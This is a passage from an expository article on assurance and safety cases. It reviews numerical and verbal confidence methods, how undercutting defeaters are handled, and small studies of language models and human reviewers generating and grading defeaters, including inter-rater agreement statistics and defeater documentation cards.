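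The table shows two of the techniques. The first uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which, like the related Subjective Logic, separates disbelief from lack of evidence. The second uses a Bayesian network, which links claims through conditional probabilities.

| Technique | Situation | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster–Shafer | 21 hazards, with good evidence for each | 0.801 |
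| Dempster–Shafer | The evidence for one hazard turns out to be bad | 0.765 |
| Dempster–Shafer | Same evidence, but 19 of the other hazards listed as one | 0.079 |
| Bayesian network | 99.9% confidence that the hazard list is complete | 90.0% |
| Bayesian network | 0.1% confidence that the hazard list is complete | 86.4% |

In the second row, the technique rates the argument as acceptable because good evidence about 20 hazards masks bad evidence about the other one. The third row describes the same system and the same evidence, so the sharp drop in confidence comes entirely from how the analysts divided up the hazards. In the last row, the technique gives 86% confidence that the system is safe, even though the assessor has almost no confidence in the hazard analysis.

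The techniques had little supporting evidence to weigh against these results. One team compared its formulas with the judgements of 31 master's students, but apparently tuned and tested the formulas on the same data. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its technique would make assessments more accurate. Most of the other teams offered only an example with a plausible answer.

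Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique may work well on average despite these extreme cases, but they want evidence that it does. They propose checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system give similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Their review predates the Munich method, which has not passed these tests either.

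### Assurance 2.0 puts probability last

Bloomfield and Rushby think many of these techniques failed because they were used both to measure confidence in an argument and to detect whether it was sound. Probability is poorly suited to the second task. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first check the logic and the evidence, then look for defeaters, and calculate probabilities only if the case passes these checks.

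Bloomfield and Rushby's own first formulas also gave unhelpful results. One multiplied the confidence in all the claims that support a conclusion. In their example, every step of the argument has three sub-claims and a side claim. If confidence in each item at the bottom is 0.99, the product is 0.96 after one level, 0.85 after two and less than 0.1 after four. A larger safety case with more evidence could therefore look worse than a small one. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), they stopped recommending this formula for general use.

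Bloomfield and Rushby's replacement takes account of why a claim has several sub-claims. If testing and static analysis (checking code without running it) both look for the same faults, each can catch some that the other misses, so confidence in the conclusion can be higher than in either sub-claim. If the sub-claims cover different circumstances, such as day and night driving, a different calculation is needed. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their method avoids the problems raised in the NASA review, but they still treat it as an additional tool, useful for comparing the cost of more evidence with the confidence it would add.

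They also describe a way for a clean record to add to confidence that comes from the argument. Let c be the confidence that a system has no fault that could cause a critical failure, and q the chance that a faulty system fails on any one trip. The probability of n trips without a critical failure is:

c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as n grows, so with c at 0.9 the probability never falls below 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a proof that it stays well above this minimum if the system has already completed more than a tenth of the n trips without failing. A regulator could therefore approve a small fleet for six months, then use its failure-free record to justify a larger fleet for the next six. This takes far less driving than the zero-event bound requires, but only because most of the confidence already comes from the argument.

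The method suits aircraft software better than a cone detector. Engineers can hope that conventional software has no dangerous faults, whereas the cone detector is known to miss about one cone in 23. A variant allows for faults that very rarely cause failures, but someone would have to show that the rest of the car compensates for the detector's misses well enough that they very rarely cause failures.

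### Certus uses words instead of decimals

Engineers seem to make little use of numerical confidence methods. Diemert and Weber (2025) give several reasons in *Certus*. For example, nobody can say why a confidence of 0.93 should be acceptable but 0.92 should not, and a manager may misread 0.93 as a 7% chance that the system will fail. Diemert and Weber instead propose Certus, a small programming language in which engineers grade their confidence from "zero" through "medium" to "certain".

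Each grade between the two extremes is a fuzzy set, so a value can belong to it partly. In one example, values from 0.6 to 0.8 fully count as "high", and values a little outside that range count partly. Engineers then write rules for combining the grades, such as "if either piece of evidence is low, the claim is low". A reviewer can read and object to such a rule more easily than a page of probability formulas.

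Certus includes a built-in rule that scores the grades from 0 to 6 and averages them, counting defeaters as negative. This reintroduces some of the problems with averages. Taken literally, the rule would combine "very high" evidence (5) with a defeater of "zero" credibility (0) to get 2.5, which it rounds down to "low". A defeater with no credibility would therefore lower confidence from "very high" to "low". Engineers can avoid this by writing a different rule, so the quality of a Certus assessment depends heavily on the rules they choose.

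*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) extends the language with several versions of the averaging rule and grades that can change with an indicator's value. For the cone detector, an engineer could set confidence to "high" while the miss rate is below 2%, "medium" up to 4% and "low" above that. In Diemert's method, the team also sets its deployment criteria before assessing the challenges and evidence. This addresses another complaint in the NASA review, that most techniques produced a number without specifying what decision it should lead to. Diemert's technical analyses and case study tested properties of Certus such as stability and scalability, but not whether its grades predict accidents.

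### What happens to an undercut warrant

Confidence expressed in words can mislead, as can confidence expressed in numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of each. In the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, American decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about seals in cold weather. A number makes a judgement precise enough to compare and dispute, but it can also hide the reason for the judgement.

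That loss matters most when a defeater undercuts a warrant. For example, a claim might rest on three premises, each with a confidence of 0.95, and on the warrant that the log is complete. If the log turns out to have recorded nothing for a month, the premises may all still be true, but they no longer support the claim. The table compares five ways of combining the premises with the warrant when confidence in the warrant is zero.

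| Method | Result | How a reader might take it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 0.71 | The claim is probably true |
| Certus's averaging rule, with "very high" premises | Medium | The claim has moderate support |
| Product of all four | 0 | The claim is false |
| Formula that treats an invalid warrant as ignorance | 0.5 | The claim is as likely as not |
| Subjective Logic, with all belief moved to uncertainty | b = 0, d = 0, u = 1 | Nobody knows |

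Only the last result describes the situation accurately. The refuting challenger would not produce that result, because it moves belief to disbelief, which suits a rebutting defeater. The earlier framework in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) also includes a "skeptical challenger", which, judging by its name, may suit a missing log better.

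The formula in the fourth row comes from Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*. If A is the support from the premises and B is the warrant, it is:

P(C) = P(A)P(B) + 0.5(1 − P(B))

They advise against expressing confidence as a probability, because it may suggest more precision than the team's knowledge can support. They prefer to mark a claim "uncertain" whenever its warrant is not established, much as Assurance 2.0 marks it "unsupported". A team that still wants a number can report it alongside that mark. Gohar and colleagues warn that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. They want teams to give a written reason whenever they dismiss a defeater, so that a reviewer can check the judgement behind the figure.

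## How reliably people and language models find, judge and record defeaters

A written reason for dismissing a defeater is useful only if somebody thought of the defeater and reviewers can tell whether the reason is good. Researchers have begun to measure how well people and language models do both. Most of the studies are small, and several reuse the same safety case from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

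### What published defeaters are about

In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) sorted published defeaters by subject to give reviewers a checklist. They searched papers from 2004 to 2024 and often found partial safety cases that mentioned no defeaters. Even after adding their own arguments about small drones, they had only six safety arguments from ten papers. Two researchers coded the defeaters independently, and the team merged overlapping codes into seven categories.

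| Category | Sub-types | Example for a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | 18 | It flew 100 times without trouble, so it is safe |
| Contextual | 5 | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery |
| Evidence validity | 4 | The tests of maximum wind speed left out turbulence |
| Requirements | 5 | The interference detector is not sensitive enough |
| Structural | 2 | The transmitter fails and there is no backup |
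| Adversarial | 1 | Somebody jams the communications |
| Uncertainty | 3 | Random turbulence makes the drone fail to avoid an obstacle |

The 18 fallacies come from a taxonomy published in 2006, so their number doesn't show that faulty logic is the most common problem. Gohar and colleagues do not report how many defeaters fell into each category, and even if they did, six arguments would be too few to determine what a reviewer should check first. They also acknowledge that the categories overlap and that a checklist could discourage people from thinking of new objections.

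For an indicator, the most useful category is evidence validity. Its sub-types include inadequate metrics, such as a wind limit that ignores the age of the airframe, and data drift, such as changes to the streets since a self-driving fleet's tests. A team could check every indicator against these sub-types, but no user study has tested whether this helps.

### Objections from language models

In an early experiment, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) asked GPT-3.5, a model behind early versions of ChatGPT, to find defeaters for one claim at a time, with no other information about the system. The claims came from the CERN case, which concerns the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and from a case about a drone's battery. Human analysts had already written 123 defeaters for the two cases. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched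 more than a third and missed 17.

This measures how many known objections the model found and doesn't account for the useless ones it also produced. Some of its suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as defeaters about budget constraints.

The model was weakest on unstated assumptions. One claim in the CERN case depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, because a similar signal could make the equipment wrongly indicate that the beam was permitted. The model did not generate this objection. Such objections are especially important for an indicator, because it can accurately measure the wrong thing.

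In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used the newer GPT-4 to generate 171 defeaters for the CERN case and a case for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The developers of the two cases reviewed the defeaters and confirmed about 43 (25%) as reasonable doubts or errors.

In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a talk about the same project, Viger (2025) reported that about 52% of the defeaters were specific about what was wrong, where in the argument it was and why it mattered. Only about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. The developers confirmed half as many defeaters as were specific, so many must have been clearly written but wrong, or not worth acting on.

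Eight practitioners also tried the method on their own safety cases. They added about 32% of the model's defeaters to those cases and found the method especially useful as a check after a first pass by hand. About 23% of the defeaters in this trial came only from people and about 30% only from the model. This is the best evidence so far that people and the model find different defeaters, although the group was small.

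Viger argues that the model's mistakes are relatively harmless here, because a bogus defeater creates false doubt instead of false confidence. That is a good argument about any single defeater, but a team that has dismissed three out of four suggestions may gain false confidence by dismissing a real problem out of habit or by assuming that a long list is complete.

### Hazards presented as defeaters

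NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) are much more sceptical. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, they found 14 works on using language models for assurance cases, six of them about defeaters. Only eight of the 14 described a study of whether the method worked. Six checked whether a model could reproduce something people had already written, as in the CoDefeater experiment.

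Graydon and Lehman object that the human examples were public before the models' training ended, so a model may have been repeating what it had seen. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what real certification requires. They conclude that there is no evidence of an ability that would extend to a full safety argument in any field.

They also noticed that many published defeaters are failure conditions, such as a loss of power. Engineers already look for these in a hazard analysis. If a search for defeaters mostly finds hazards, a team needs to know whether it finds more of them than the hazard analysis did, and how much effort that takes.

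The CoDefeater results support this criticism. Gohar and Lutz reported five useful defeaters that the analysts of the drone battery had overlooked:

- A faulty component drains the battery.
- An emergency elsewhere makes the flight longer.
- The drone misses a waypoint and has to go back.
- Searching for a lost GPS signal uses extra power.
- The drone has to keep dodging something, such as attacking birds.

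All five are events that could leave the battery short of charge, and a thorough hazard analysis should include them, but none identifies a flaw in the reasoning. The model missed the doubt about the 10 MHz signal, which did identify such a flaw.

The distinction isn't absolute, because a missing hazard defeats the claim that the hazard log is complete. But an operator that wants to test the reasoning behind an indicator should ask about that reasoning explicitly. "How could the log look good while cars are missing pedestrians?" is more likely to produce undercutting defeaters than "What could make a car miss a pedestrian?", which will produce hazards.

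Graydon and Lehman also suggest comparing language models with cheaper aids for people, such as a checklist of common defeaters. The taxonomy could supply the checklist, but none of the studies described here has made the comparison.

### Two reviewers and 75 explanations

Once a team has a list of objections, it has to judge how good each one is. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), who had also worked on the indicator argument, examined how far two reviewers agreed about Viger's defeaters in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*. The reviewers had graded the what, where and why of each defeater, giving each part a 0 if it was missing or unusable, a 1 if it was generic, and a 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

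One defeater was that the effectiveness of the cruise control's radar and machine-learning system was uncertain because nobody had analysed the system's internal workings. The "what" scored 1 because it was vague, the "where" scored 0 because it named no claim, and the "why" scored 2 because it explained that failures might be impossible to predict or prevent.

Raw agreement can be misleading because two people who guess will sometimes give the same grade. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then:

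κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control (75 defeaters) | CERN (97 defeaters) |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where it applies | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

Agreement was highest on where, which is the easiest part to check because a defeater either names a claim or doesn't. The lowest value is for why in the cruise control case. The reviewers gave the same grade to 42 of the 75 explanations, so p_o is 0.56. One reviewer gave one 0, nineteen 1s and fifty-five 2s, and the other gave one 0, twenty-four 1s and fifty 2s. Chance agreement is therefore:

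p_e = (1 × 1 + 19 × 24 + 55 × 50)/75² ≈ 0.57

This is slightly more than the observed 0.56, so kappa is just below zero.

Part of the reason is that the grades are skewed. When both people give a 2 about 70% of the time, they will often agree by chance, and kappa corrects for that. If they had used the three grades equally often, chance agreement would have been one third, and the same 56% agreement would have produced a kappa of 0.34.

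However, skew does not explain everything. One reviewer called 19 of the 75 explanations generic and the other called 24 generic, but the totals imply that they agreed on only five or six of these. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about six (19 × 24/75). The reviewers agreed that most explanations were good, but showed no sign of agreeing on which ones were weak.

Gohar and Lutz reported a much higher kappa of 0.81, but their reviewers had the easier task of judging whether a model's defeater resembled one written by a person. The reviewers also discussed their answers before the final kappa was calculated. It is apparently easier to agree on whether two defeaters are alike than on whether a defeater is good.

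The choice of reviewer therefore matters in a safety case. Two reviewers with the same training might keep quite different sets of objections to an indicator. A second reviewer is particularly useful for checking the objections that the first wants to discard.

### What an automated grader learned

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to reduce this subjectivity with software. They trained classifiers to grade the what and the why, mainly on defeaters that the two reviewers had graded the same way. They tested the classifiers on 92 other defeaters, most of which the reviewers had graded differently on at least one of the two parts. Their preferred version had an average F1 score of 0.84. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of items with a given grade that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that grade.

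The score of 0.84 may be less impressive than it sounds, because it appears to count an answer as correct if it matches either reviewer. The reviewers gave only 1s and 2s for the what and the why in the test, so whenever they disagreed, either a 1 or a 2 would match one of them.

A program that gave every part a 2 would match at least one reviewer on about 93% of the 184 parts, an estimate based on the published grades and kappas. The trained classifier behaved similarly, giving a 2 to 92% of the parts, while one reviewer gave a 2 to 55% and the other to 68%. The classifier's F1 scores against each reviewer separately ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

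Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the classifier agreed with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other. But they had selected the test cases for disagreement, which by itself lowers the kappa between reviewers. The classifier's kappas with the reviewers ranged from −0.09 to 0.34.

Training on cases the experts agreed on is sensible if the aim is to learn a shared standard. But those cases are probably the clearest ones, and the disputed cases have no accepted answer to score the classifier against. The test therefore shows that the classifier's grades usually fall within the range of expert opinion, but not that they identify which expert was right. A better target would be whether the developers confirmed the defeater as a real problem, which Viger and his colleagues had already asked them.

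### Language models as reviewers

A language model can also review a whole safety case. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published GSN cases for two car systems, a drug infusion pump and a messaging server. They used four review criteria from the GSN standard and three prompt styles, and ran each combination five times, for 960 reviews.

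The models graded each case from 1 (correct) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average grades all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but they rarely agreed on individual grades. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. As with the human reviewers, the narrow range of grades probably lowers these values.

The reviews were rated more informative than useful. When the prompt set out the steps of the review, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.1 to 1.25 for informativeness and 2.7 to 3 for usefulness on the criterion that covers defeaters, again on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). One of its better objections was that the same operational test logs might not support both a claim about the design of a self-driving system and a claim about its operation.

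The models also made simple mistakes. The infusion pump case used the label G3 for two different goals, and Gemini reported that both lacked evidence when one had it. None of the models consistently found all the duplicate labels, although an ordinary script could. The models also criticised cases for relying on outside documents that the models had not been given.

One person scored all 960 reviews after agreeing on guidelines with a colleague. Someone else might have scored them quite differently, given how far Viger's two reviewers diverged.

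These models are dated, so the results are a poor guide to what current ones can do. Better models may well find more hidden assumptions and make fewer clerical errors. Researchers would still need an agreed standard for which objections are good, because without one they can't measure how much better a new model is.

### A card for each defeater

Some disagreement may come from how little people write down. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." They reviewed 46 papers, including some on AI evaluation and software requirements, and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. The criteria cover where the defeater came from, whether others can audit it, why it matters, how the team dealt with it and what people argued about.

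The card turns these criteria into six questions. This invented example concerns the fleet that finds missed pedestrians by comparing its camera with its lidar:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The log leaves out pedestrians whom both sensors missed. This undercuts the step from the log to the claim that the cars miss no more than one pedestrian in 1,000. |
| Why? | The operator assumes that the sensors fail independently. Severity is high, because these misses are the most likely to end in a collision. |
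| Who? | A safety reviewer and a sensor engineer, without automated tools |
| When? | In low sun or heavy rain. Reconsider after any change to either sensor. |
| Where? | The detection log, for driving on city streets |
| How? | Compare the log each month with video from roadside cameras at ten crossings. Misses elsewhere remain a residual risk. |

The card also has a version number, a date and a status, which here would be "open". Filling in the last row makes the team consider how much video it needs. If each of 1,000 people in the video was detected by at least one sensor, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of three joint misses in 1,000. The claim allows only one in 1,000, so the team needs video of about 3,000 people.

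Gohar and colleagues published two full examples, one for a drone and one for a circuit made of DNA, and released twelve more cards. The drone example shows that a complete card can still contain weak reasoning. Its defeater is that the drone's sensors may disagree when an obstacle is partly hidden or the radar picture is cluttered. The proposed remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which would not reduce radar clutter. The card also counts any delay over 1.5 seconds as a violation, although the limit is two seconds. Putting the problem and the remedy on one page makes such gaps easier to notice, but someone still has to check for them.

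Filling in the cards also takes time. If each took 20 minutes, documenting all 171 of Viger's defeaters would take 57 hours. A team could reasonably reserve full cards for objections that survive a first screening, provided it keeps a short note of why it rejected the rest.

Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out objections, misclassifies them or picks easy ones to make its case look robust. A neat set of cards could make such a case more convincing. They suggest protections such as outside assessment and automated searches of logs and failure histories. Gohar and colleagues have not yet run a user study, so it is unknown whether engineers who use the cards record better objections or agree about them more often.

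### Whether any of this prevents accidents

The empirical evidence for the value of safety cases themselves is also "weak", according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021). All three work at the University of York, where GSN began, so this was not a hostile verdict. They found that the main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Reports of successful large projects were little more than detailed anecdotes.

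Habli and colleagues point out that weak evidence does not mean safety cases are ineffective, and that few safety activities have been shown to work. But time spent on a safety case could be spent on something else, so the fair comparison is with alternatives such as detailed prescriptive standards.

They outlined a study that would make this comparison for aircraft software, testing a GSN safety case against a hazard log and against the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first assess how well engineers understood and controlled the ways software could contribute to a hazard, then count software-related safety events over five years. They thought it plausible that a clearer and more rigorous argument would help with an aircraft that taxis itself but make little difference to conventional wheel brakes. They acknowledged that the study would be expensive and did not carry it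 out.

None of the studies described here links recorded challenges to fewer accidents or tests whether challenge claims lead to better indicators. The meta-indicators have not yet had a field trial.

Accidents are hard to study as an outcome because they are rare. Suppose recording challenges halved the rate of a serious event that otherwise happens once in 10 million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 68 events in total, or roughly 450 million miles with challenges recorded and as many without. Even then, the difference might arise because more careful companies are more likely to record challenges.

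Testing the indicators would be much cheaper. Two groups of engineers could choose indicators for the same car, with only one group writing challenge claims first. Researchers could then replay fleet data containing known faults and compare how many each set detected, and how early. They would need an operator willing to share its data, and enough groups to separate the effect of the method from the engineers' skill.
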